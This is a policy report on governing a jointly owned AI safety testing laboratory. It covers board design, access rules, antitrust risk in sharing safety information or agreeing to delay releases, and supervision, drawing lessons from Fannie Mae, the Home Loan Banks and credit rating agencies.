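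At first each owner chose two of the company's four board members, and decisions needed support from both sides. This protected each owner from the other, but it also let either block a change that helped its rival more. In 2020 the regulator ended the requirement for both sides to agree and made room on the board for an independent chairman and other independent members.

Equal owners can also agree too easily to keep competitors out. Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac would gain much from letting a third company use the platform to compete with them. If only their representatives sat on the board, all four could vote against that company's application.

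This case is weak evidence that two rivals will cooperate under ordinary regulation. The agency ran and regulated both companies, so it could order them to build the platform and rewrite their agreement. A regulator without those powers would need to settle the independent seats and a tie-breaking method before the owners signed.

### The case against government shareholdings

Critics would keep governments out of such companies altogether. R Street, an American free-market think tank, argues that even a small government stake leads to political interference and slower innovation. It was responding to proposals for the government to own part of AI companies, but its evidence comes from older industries.

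In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the car maker Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent. It then used its votes to defeat a proposal, backed by Renault's board, to give every share one vote. At Airbus, production problems with the A380 airliner in 2006 led the French president and the German chancellor to negotiate over which country would lose jobs. R Street blames the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow adoption of broadband.

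The Renault and Airbus cases are good evidence that governments use their shares for political ends. The broadband case is less convincing. R Street contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, but the Norwegian and Swedish governments also owned large stakes in their main telephone companies. A privately owned company with an old copper network would have had the same reason to protect it.

R Street uses "golden share" for almost any government stake, including the French government's ordinary shares in Renault. Its American example, U.S. Steel, does involve a true golden share. R Street says the Trump administration used its special rights to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The golden share in NATS could not have blocked such a closure because it covered only the company's share structure and the government's right to appoint directors. A designer can therefore limit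 interference by keeping the list of vetoes short and leaving out ordinary business decisions.

NATS does not fit the critics' account very well. R Street's main worry about Renault was that a government can be both shareholder and regulator. But in May 2002 the CAA, which is legally independent of ministers, provisionally refused the full price increase NATS wanted, even though the government owned 49 per cent of the company and needed it to survive. The government did the most harm as a seller, by accepting so much debt in the company in return for a higher sale price. It would have had the same temptation if it had sold every share, and it would have cared less about what happened afterwards.

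Comsat is a poor test of government shareholding, because the government owned none of its stock. Its early success does show that a company can innovate rapidly with presidential appointees on its board. But Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade, so Comsat could succeed without being as quick or efficient as a company with many rivals. Comsat's later trouble raising capital came from limits Congress had placed on private owners. Critics who want to protect a company from politics should worry about such limits as well as government shares.

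### Access as a separate decision

A board can be well balanced and still shut out a newcomer, because all its members may gain from doing so. Suppose the laboratory's five owners split its $120 million bill by revenue, and a sixth firm with revenue of $5 billion applies to join. Its payments would save the largest owner, which has revenue of $60 billion, only $2.4 million a year. But that owner would lose $60 million in sales if the newcomer took a thousandth of its business.

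Lower fees are therefore unlikely to make owners welcome a competitor. The charter should give no owner a veto over a rival's application, and staff or independent directors should make the decision. Congress took a similar precaution with Comsat in the 1962 Act, requiring the FCC to ensure that carriers had fair access to the satellites rather than relying on the board.

A rule on prices does not guarantee access. The Federal Reserve Banks must charge members and non-members the same fees, but a bank can use their payment systems directly only if it has a master account with one of them. Custodia, a Wyoming bank that specialises in digital assets, applied for an account in 2020. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City refused, and Custodia argued in court that federal law entitled every eligible bank to an account.

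In October 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Reserve Banks may refuse an account even to a legally eligible bank. The Supreme Court declined to hear Custodia's appeal on 16 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *FinTech Five* (2026). The Reserve Banks therefore keep their discretion, although the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Tenth Circuit was right.

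The case for discretion is reasonable, because nobody can write criteria in advance that cover every risk from a new kind of business. But discretion is more dangerous when the applicant's competitors own the facility, because they can describe a commercial objection as a safety concern and the applicant may have no way to prove otherwise.

American derivatives exchanges have less freedom to turn customers away, because they must offer impartial access. Several had blocked traders in certain states, which reduced the risk of trouble with state gambling authorities. In November 2026 their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, decided that the law generally does not allow this, and gave the exchanges 30 days to stop or explain why they could not.

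The laboratory could normally admit any firm that meets its published criteria, but let staff refuse a firm if they see a risk the criteria do not cover. The staff would have to give written reasons, and the firm could appeal to the supervising agency. Both stages need deadlines, because many young companies could not survive a dispute as long as Custodia's, which lasted six years. If the staff and the agency each had 60 days, an applicant would have a final answer in about four months. Refusing a rival may also break competition law, but appealing to the agency would usually be quicker than suing.

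Under equal terms, a firm whose product takes twice as long to test could still fairly pay twice as much. Intelsat had a stricter rule against charging countries different prices. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, although it faced less competition there. Poor countries benefited, but Forethought counts the rule among the reasons rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat.

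Owners that cannot keep a rival out may still be able to make it wait. Air traffic controllers normally handle aircraft in the order they arrive, with exceptions that keep traffic moving safely. The laboratory could likewise handle tests in the order it receives them, publish its waiting list, and ask the supervising agency to approve any urgent test moved ahead of others.

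## Keeping cooperation within competition law

If the owners of a shared laboratory keep a rival waiting, they may violate both their own charter and antitrust law, the American term for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Businesses and customers that lose money from such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. A federal charter does not by itself exempt a private corporation or its members from antitrust law.

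Shared facilities attract antitrust lawsuits because they can shut out a competitor that needs them, or pass one member's commercial secrets to another. Their meetings also give rivals a regular opportunity to agree on prices or hold back products. Any of this can happen even if the members founded the facility for good reasons.

### Cases on access, membership and standards

In the early twentieth century, fourteen railways owned the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis. It controlled the city's two railway bridges across the Mississippi and the ferry. Ten other railways served the city, and an outsider could share the facilities only if every director agreed.

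The Supreme Court accepted in 1912 that a single terminal system served St. Louis better than several. It let the owners keep the system but required them to let any railway become an owner on reasonable terms, and to let railways that didn't want to buy in use the terminals at about the same cost as the owners. The laboratory's owners would be in a similar position if it were the only place that could run a test its customers insisted on.

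A facility can face such a ruling even if it has rivals, as the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, did. AP's board could admit a newspaper without an entry fee if it competed with no member. But if a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10 per cent of everything AP had collected since 1900 from the applicant's competitors.

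In 1945 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the Associated Press (AP) from considering whether an applicant would compete with a member. AP could still reject newspapers for other reasons. Its fee was suspect because it applied only to members' competitors, so the laboratory could probably still ask any latecomer for a share of the construction costs.

The third case is about a vote on a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt. In 1980 one of its panels approved a proposal to allow plastic tubing for electrical wiring, which threatened sales of steel tubing. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. One company, Allied Tube, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director.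 The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies had not broken the association's rules. They argued that governments would adopt the code, so the campaign was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), partly because many of the association's members had a financial interest in the outcome. The plastic tubing company kept a jury award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

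A laboratory that sets standards can make this tactic harder by giving the vote to a technical panel that limits the seats for each industry. It could also require people to be members for a year before they vote, and ask the panel to publish its reasons.

### When shared data weakens competition

Agri Stats, a data company in Indiana, collected figures directly from the accounting systems of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the figures and sent back reports, some weekly, comparing each processor's prices with its rivals' prices. It refused to sell these reports to supermarkets, restaurants or farmers. The federal government and six states sued, and the two sides proposed a settlement in May 2026.

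Processors used Agri Stats' reports to find products they could charge more for, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that looked low as to cut one that looked high. He estimated that when Agri Stats later suspended its pork and turkey reports, this lowered pork prices by up to 14.7 per cent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent.

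According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that the government had no empirical evidence of price rises across the market. The case settled, so no trial tested Rysman's estimates. Agri Stats had suspended the reports because of private lawsuits, which may also have made processors more careful about their prices. The suspension may therefore explain only part of the fall.

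The Justice Department considers an information exchange riskier if it covers prices, output or costs, identifies individual firms, and uses recent data. The risk also grows if only one side of the market can see the information. A trusted intermediary can increase the risk too, because firms have more confidence in audited figures.

Methods that help firms trust one another can also look like collusion. Agri Stats required complete data from every plant, and tried to win over the meat company Tyson by promising to bring in two of its rivals. The complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026) cites both facts against Agri Stats. A testing laboratory also needs complete, accurate data and might need to promise each firm that its rivals will join. Its legal risk is much lower than Agri Stats's if the data cover product faults and exclude prices and production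 plans.

The settlement, which needed court approval, would end Agri Stats's sales reports. Other data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflected production decisions, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*. The company would also have to sell its reports to any interested American buyer and answer to a monitor for seven years.

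### Lawful routes and their limits

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without examining their effects. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually apply this rule to a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of more than 50 chemical companies that share audits of their suppliers.

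Under the rule of reason, a useful project gets a fair hearing, but its members may have to go through an expensive lawsuit to get one. The table shows how other routes can reduce that risk.

| Route | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason | Automatic condemnation | A long lawsuit and triple damages |
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Triple damages for the activities in the notice | Lawsuits for actual losses |
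| Protection for standards bodies | Triple damages against the body itself, if it gives notice | Lawsuits against the firms that take part |
| Justice Department business review letter | An unexpected lawsuit from the department | Lawsuits from states and private parties |
| Immunity by statute | Antitrust claims within the statute's terms | Conduct outside those terms, and repeal |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, testing and production. To also avoid triple damages, members must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes their names and the project's purpose. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information that the project doesn't need, and it generally excludes agreements to restrict the sale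 of members' other products.

Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The law does not protect the firms that vote on the body's standards, so Allied Tube would still have been liable.

Firms can also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. In 2000 the department told a research institute for electricity companies that it did not intend to challenge a plan to share information about cyber threats. The institute had promised to keep discussion of prices out of the exchange. The department's reply to such a request covers only the conduct the firms disclosed, and the department can later change its position.

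Statutory immunity is the strongest protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Congress originally set the Act to expire in 2025, so companies that relied on it depended on Congress to renew it.

Being supervised by an agency doesn't always make an institution immune from antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokerage firms without giving a reason. The SEC supervised the exchange's rules but had no power to review this decision, so the Court saw no reason to exempt the decision from antitrust law. A charter that grants immunity should list the decisions it covers and let an agency review each of them.

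### Guidance from the agencies

Firms have had less guidance on how officials would treat a joint project since 2023, when the agencies withdrew policy statements on health care that firms in other industries had also followed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026), the statements had treated a data exchange as less risky if a third party ran it, the data were fairly old, and the data combined enough sources to hide each firm's identity.

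In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. This removed "safety zones" for joint projects, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) point out. The general zone covered projects whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. A research project could also qualify if at least three independent groups were able to do similar work. Neither zone would have been much help to a laboratory whose owners made up most of their industry.

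In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on a replacement. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said in September that the administration was also considering whether to update separate guidance on cybersecurity. In November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety. Until the agencies publish that guidance, a business review letter is probably the best way for a new laboratory to learn the department's view before opening.

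### The 2026 dispute over AI developers

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises his plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, which requires no agreement between competitors. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, possibly including caps on the computing power used to train models. Other governments would eventually join.

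Amodei wanted the American government to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations. He worried that safety research was falling behind because developers were using AI to build more capable AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already argued that the mere possibility of an antitrust case could discourage developers from working together on safety.

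Three days after the essay appeared, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". He thought these companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors.

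Some smaller developers agreed with him. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

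Many opponents of an exemption still support cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also writes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

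Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

The two sides disagree more about joint limits on development than about safety conversations. Lehane was defending conversations, whereas Amodei's plan also included limits. Ferguson's objection is strongest if the leading companies choose the limits and the government then imposes them on newcomers. It is much weaker against a shared incident-reporting system that newcomers can join.

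Officials' assurances can't stop private parties from suing. A statute could protect developers from such suits by granting immunity for exchanges of specified kinds of safety information, as Congress did for information about cyber threats. Developers would not need a general exemption from competition law.

### Sharing safety information or agreeing to delay

Suppose the laboratory discovers that a sequence of prompts makes several firms' AI models reveal passwords. It can send all five firms the test and a description of the fault. Each firm can then check its own model and, if it finds the fault, may decide to postpone a release. This resembles sharing technical information about cyber threats, which the agencies said in a 2014 policy statement was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

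If the five firms instead agree that nobody will release a model before March, they have restricted output. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat such an agreement as illegal per se, in which case a safety defense would be unlikely to succeed. Customers would have to wait even for a model without the fault, and no firm could win business by fixing its model sooner.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price for engineering work, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that firms can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Competing firms would therefore find it hard to defend a joint delay even when the danger is real, because they would be making much the same argument.

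The table compares several things the laboratory might help its members do.

| Activity | Antitrust risk | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Let outsiders use the methods too |
| Reporting incidents | Low if reports are technical | Remove customers' names, prices and release plans |
| Comparing products before release | Moderate, because results may reveal rivals' plans | Give each firm only its own results until release |
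| Setting a standard for certification | Moderate, because the standard may exclude rivals | Use an independent panel with an appeal |
| Agreeing to delay products | High | Let each firm decide, or ask the government to order a delay |

Certification is hard to classify under competition law. A firm may be legally free to sell a model without the laboratory's certificate, but if customers refuse to buy uncertified models, a failed test works like a ban. The standard should therefore measure a specific danger, and the laboratory should certify each model as soon as it passes. A rule that withheld every certificate until all five firms were ready would be hard to distinguish from an agreement to delay.

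Firms that think everyone should slow down can still ask the government to require it, or ask the supervising agency to suspend sales if it has an emergency power to do so. Public officials make the decision in both cases. Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even when the lobbyists would profit from the law they want.

### Safeguards inside the institution

The laboratory needs an information firewall that stops people at one firm from seeing another firm's data. Only the laboratory's own staff should handle raw data, and none of them should be on loan from a member. Directors who work for members should see budgets and total workloads, but not unpublished results for individual products. The laboratory could require employees who leave for a member firm to wait a year before working on a competing product.

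Even a booking can be sensitive, since a firm that reserves a test for May probably plans a release soon afterwards. If the laboratory publishes its waiting list to show that it treats everyone fairly, it should replace firms' names with codes. With only five firms, rivals may still guess which firm a code represents. It might then be better to show each firm only its own position and let the supervising agency check the full list.

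Aggregation also works poorly with few contributors. If two firms average 12 incidents and one of them had 8, that firm can work out that the other had 16. If the same average covers all five firms, it learns only that the other four averaged 13.

The withdrawn health-care statements required at least five contributors, none of which could supply more than a quarter of the data behind any figure. Five firms could meet that test with a simple average, because each would supply a fifth of the data, but they would fail it if the laboratory weighted the average by revenue and one firm earned half the total.

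Aggregation and delay suit commercial data, but they can defeat the purpose of a safety warning. A firm can't fix a fault it learns about only as part of a total, and 45 days is a long time to leave a fault unfixed. The laboratory should send out technical details immediately, without naming the firm that reported them. It should withhold commercial details or release them later as totals.

The laboratory's own lawyer should approve the agenda for every meeting between members, attend the meeting and take minutes. If someone mentions a price or a release date, the lawyer should stop the discussion and record the interruption in the minutes. Firms can reduce the risk further by sending safety engineers instead of sales or product managers. Each firm should decide on its releases separately and record its reasons, in case a court later asks whether it acted alone.

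Publishing results gives customers and newcomers the same information that members have. The Justice Department let an Agri Stats subsidiary continue its price reports because they were less detailed and available to anyone interested. The laboratory could publish its test methods and the final results for products on sale. If a result would help attackers exploit a fault, the laboratory could withhold it until the firms had fixed the fault or a deadline had passed, so that no firm could keep a bad result secret indefinitely.

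## Supervising the institution, spotting failure and ending it

A laboratory can have an information firewall on paper and still let its directors read their rivals' results. The supervising agency must have the powers to discover and stop this when the laboratory is set up, because few politicians will vote to restrain an institution that seems to be doing well.

### The powers a supervisor needs

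In 1992 Congress created a specialised supervisor for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight. The office could inspect the two companies but could not change their minimum capital requirements, which Congress had written into the statute. Congress also set the office's budget each year, so the companies could lobby against its funding. If one of them got into trouble, the office could appoint a conservator to restore it to health, but not a receiver to close it and pay its creditors from whatever was left.

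In July 2008, Congress replaced the office with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which also supervises the Federal Home Loan Banks. FHFA can set capital requirements, remove directors, order a company to stop an unsafe practice, and appoint either a conservator or a receiver. It charges its costs to the companies it supervises, so it does not depend on Congress for money. FHFA had existed for less than six weeks when it took over both mortgage companies.

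The laboratory's supervisor would need similar powers. It should approve changes to the laboratory's rules and fee formula, much as the SEC approves FINRA's rules. It should also be able to order a specific change by a set date. If it could only close the laboratory, it would hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster, and the managers would know that. It should also be able to remove a director, so that it could deal with one person who leaks data while the tests continue.

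A supervisor also needs to see records for itself. The Home Loan Banks lend to thousands of financial institutions that other regulators inspect. According to FHFA's *FHLBank System at 100* (2023), the Banks generally receive the inspection reports only if they ask, sometimes long after the regulators have found a problem. FHFA has no direct access to the reports. The laboratory's supervisor should be able to open any test file without notice and have an outside expert repeat the test.

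The supervisor should not be able to change a test result, because a government could use that power to protect a favoured company. If it doubts a result, the supervisor can order a new test and publish its reasons.

### Private gain and public loss

Fannie Mae began as a government agency in 1938 and became a shareholder-owned company in 1968. Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 with the Home Loan Banks as its owners, and it became publicly traded in 1989. Both companies guaranteed mortgage securities, promising to pay investors if homeowners defaulted. They also borrowed money to buy mortgages and securities for themselves.

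Both companies could borrow cheaply because of their implicit guarantee, and Fannie Mae advertised the benefits. The Congressional Research Service describes a national campaign in which the company suggested that its special status cut mortgage rates by a quarter of a percentage point and helped 400,000 families get mortgages.

The guarantee also gave the companies a reason to grow. A company that could borrow at 0.4 percentage points less than a private rival would save $400 million a year on $100 billion of debt and $800 million on $200 billion. Lenders normally charge a company more as its debts grow faster than its capital, but these lenders were relying on the government. The statute did little to restrain the companies either, because it required capital of only 2.5 per cent of the mortgages a company held, or $2.5 billion for every $100 billion, and 0.45 per cent of those it guaranteed.

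The earliest warning at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was the growth of their mortgage holdings, which rose by about 21 per cent a year between 1990 and 2003. Accounting scandals followed. Freddie Mac had understated its profits by about $5 billion to make its growth look steadier, while Fannie Mae had overstated its own by about $6 billion. The supervisor found that Fannie Mae's executives had manipulated the accounts to reach targets that triggered their bonuses.

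The supervisor imposed penalties and limited how many mortgages the companies could hold, but they kept taking on riskier loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, calculated that by the end of 2007 the companies owned or guaranteed $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital. It also found that they had spent $164 million on lobbying in a decade.

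House prices were already falling, and on 6 September 2008 FHFA put both companies into conservatorship. Their shares became almost worthless, but the Treasury's support protected the bondholders, who had been right to expect a rescue. The Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion and has since received about $300 billion in dividends. But taxpayers had carried an enormous risk for years without charging for it, while the companies' shareholders and executives kept the profits.

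Some critics blame the government's housing policy. The Congressional Budget Office sees a tension between careful lending and the goals that regulators set for financing affordable homes. The inquiry commission concluded that these goals contributed only marginally to the companies' losses. One member, Peter Wallison, dissented and blamed housing policy for the crisis. More capital would have absorbed more of the losses in either case.

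A laboratory with little debt is unlikely to fail in this way. Its charter could limit borrowing to a few months' income and state that the government will not repay the laboratory's debts. The limit is the more useful protection, because the statement alone would not persuade lenders, who ignored similar ones from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### Drift from purpose

Congress created the Federal Home Loan Banks in 1932, after the Great Depression had devastated the housing market. Most mortgages then came from thrifts, small savings institutions that often had sound loans but not enough cash. A thrift could pledge its mortgages to its regional Home Loan Bank in return for a loan, called an advance, and use the money to make more mortgages.

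Members have owned all of the Banks' stock since 1951. A member buys a minimum amount of stock to join, and buys more with each advance, typically 4 to 5 per cent of the advance's value. Borrowing $100 million therefore typically means buying $4 million to $5 million of stock. The Bank may buy this extra stock back after the member repays the advance. Nobody can trade the stock on an exchange.

The eleven Banks are jointly liable for the system's bonds, so if one fails, the others must pay its debts. This makes the bonds safer, but the Congressional Budget Office warns that it may encourage a Bank to take risks, because the other ten would share the losses. The system has never needed direct federal help. Several Banks lost money on mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis, and the Seattle Bank eventually merged with a stronger one.

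The Banks' connection to housing weakened in stages. In 1982 Congress removed the statutory limits on what members could pledge as collateral. In 1989 it admitted commercial banks and credit unions with at least 10 per cent of their assets in home mortgages. By June 2023 commercial banks made up 57 per cent of members and thrifts only 9 per cent. FHFA limits what members can pledge but not how they spend most of the money they borrow. Most new mortgages now come from nonbank lenders, which cannot join. Getter (2025), in *The Federal Home Loan Bank System and Selected Policy*, explains that they are excluded largely because no federal or state regulator oversees their financial soundness.

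FHFA applies the 10 per cent test only when an institution joins. In 2014 it proposed making the test an ongoing requirement, but dropped the idea after many commenters objected. Silvergate Bank in California shows why this mattered. It passed the test in 1997 and operated as a traditional bank until 2013, when it began to focus on cryptocurrency companies. It could still borrow from the Home Loan Bank of San Francisco because short-term advances did not have to support housing. The change in Silvergate's business was visible ten years before the bank closed.

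When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Silvergate's depositors withdrew their money, and the bank replaced some of those deposits with advances. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank also borrowed heavily as they lost deposits. Silvergate repaid its advances and announced in March 2023 that it would close. The other three failed within two months.

| Bank | What happened to its advances |
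|---|---|
| Silvergate | It repaid them before closing |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The FDIC repaid $30 billion |
| Signature | The FDIC repaid $11.2 billion in instalments |
| First Republic | JPMorgan Chase took them on when it bought the bank |

The Home Loan Banks lost nothing because they always take collateral worth more than the advance and, if a member bank fails, have a claim on that collateral ahead of the FDIC. This protection may increase the FDIC's losses, which other banks then cover through higher insurance premiums. It also gives the Home Loan Banks less reason to check whether a borrower is healthy. FHFA found that some had relied too much on collateral in 2023.

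The evidence on whether advances make banks riskier is mixed. FHFA's review cites Stojanovic, Vaughan and Yeager (2008), who found no link between advances and bank failures. It also cites Davidson and Simpson (2016), who found that banks heading for default took more risk when they had more advances. Neither study shows that the advances caused the risk.

The 2023 failures are also weaker evidence of drift than they first appear. Only Silvergate had largely abandoned housing. Signature had lent against nearly 3,000 apartment buildings, and about two-thirds of First Republic's assets were property loans or mortgage securities. Other members survived the same panic with help from the Home Loan Banks, which made a record $675.6 billion of advances in one week.

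The subsidy is a stronger reason for concern. In March 2024 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the implicit guarantee cut the Banks' borrowing costs by 0.4 percentage points, worth $6.3 billion that year. Tax and regulatory exemptions brought the total to $7.3 billion. The Banks must spend 10 per cent of their income on affordable housing. The office estimated this at $350 million, or less than 5 per cent of the subsidy. It thought almost all of the remaining $6.9 billion probably went to members, through cheap advances and dividends. Members may pass some of it on to borrowers, but the office could not estimate how much mortgage rates fell.

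Taxpayers do pay for this, though the Banks' defenders dispute it. The American Banker opinion article *Critics Have Misread CBOs Report on FHLBanks* (2024) argues that investors bear the cost by accepting lower returns on the Banks' bonds. But investors accept those returns because they think the government would rescue the Banks, so taxpayers are providing insurance without charging a premium. The tax exemptions also cost governments money directly.

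The defenders have a better case on benefits. National Mortgage News' *FHLBank benefits at least 1.9 times guarantee costs* reports an Urban Institute study that put the benefits at $13.2 billion a year or more, almost twice the net subsidy. The Council of Federal Home Loan Banks (2026), the Banks' trade association, says they have given more than $9 billion in housing grants since 1990 and argues that they carry out their mission by lending reliably to members. However, the Banks' own *Federal Home Loan Banks Deploy $1.1 Billion in Housing and Community Investment* (2026) cites research that attributes $1.8 trillion of extra lending by members to the Banks, of which only $850 billion was for homes. The Banks may be useful to the economy but do much less for housing than their name suggests.

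In its 2023 review, FHFA planned to clarify the Banks' mission, measure how well they fulfilled it, and consider cheaper loans for members with a strong connection to housing. It also supported doubling the required spending on affordable housing, which only Congress could do. By 2026, however, House Republicans had draft bills to strengthen the Banks' general lending role, as Williams (2026) reports in *Republicans tout Federal Home Loan Banks' liquidity role*.

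Congress approved many of the steps that took the Banks away from housing, so their managers are not solely to blame. An institution may need a new purpose when its market changes, but the legislature should choose that purpose openly and reconsider the subsidy at the same time. The laboratory could face the same problem if it began selling consultancy because that paid better than safety tests. Its charter should require a public decision once such work exceeds, for example, a fifth of its income.

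### Payment by the companies under review

A company that sells bonds usually pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. A common explanation for the change is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

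The change let economists compare the two ways of charging, because for a few years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds before 1974. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging issuers. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as on bonds likely to bring in higher fees.

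The conflict grew worse when banks began turning mortgages into complicated securities. A few large banks arranged many of the deals, and each could take its business to another agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The inquiry commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's triple-A mortgage securities.

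Those downgrades do not prove that fees influenced the ratings, because the agencies may honestly have failed to predict the fall in house prices. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) provides better evidence from 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that bundle other debts together. One leading agency used a model to calculate how much of each deal deserved a triple-A rating, but often gave that rating to a larger share. The deals with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Griffin and Tang could not see the analysts' motives, but a supervisor could have noticed the adjustments before any of the securities failed.

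The reforms changed how rating agencies work but not who pays them. In 2009 the SEC barred them from advising on the design of securities they rate and kept analysts out of discussions about fees. In 2010 Congress required the SEC to inspect every registered agency each year and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign an agency to each new security, but the SEC never adopted one.

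Tougher rules can also make rating agencies too harsh. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the 2010 law. Agencies may do this to avoid being punished for generous ratings.

Defenders of the current system reply that other payers would have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one who plans to buy it gains from a low one. Insurers may want generous ratings because their regulators let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. If investors paid, small ones might not see the ratings. Governments also issue bonds, so a publicly funded agency would have to rate its own funder's debt. S&P cut the rating of the United States in August 2011, and a public agency might have found that harder.

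This reply shows that changing the payer would not remove bias. But much of the trouble comes from letting the issuer choose the rating agency, and a designer can prevent that while still charging the issuer. The laboratory could collect a levy and let the supervising agency assign any outside evaluators. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They propose tying several years of funding to access to the companies' models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

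### Warning signs to track

The table turns the three cases into checks that a supervisor could make every year.

| Failure | Early sign | Figure to track | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gain with public loss | Debt grows quickly, but lenders do not demand higher interest | Capital as a share of everything the institution owns or guarantees | Require more capital, limit borrowing, or charge for the guarantee |
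| Drift from purpose | Users no longer do the work that qualified them to join | Share of the institution's activity that serves its stated purpose | Repeat the entry test regularly; make the legislature approve any new purpose |
| Payment by the companies under review | Staff often depart from their own method in a payer's favour | Number, size and direction of those departures | Let an independent body assign the evaluator; repeat a sample of tests |

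Institutions usually publish figures that make them look successful, and these may not reveal the problem. At the end of 2025 the Home Loan Banks had record retained earnings of $32.7 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA gives annual update on FHLBs, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2026). Those earnings are good evidence that the banks are financially sound, but they don't show whether the banks are helping people buy homes.

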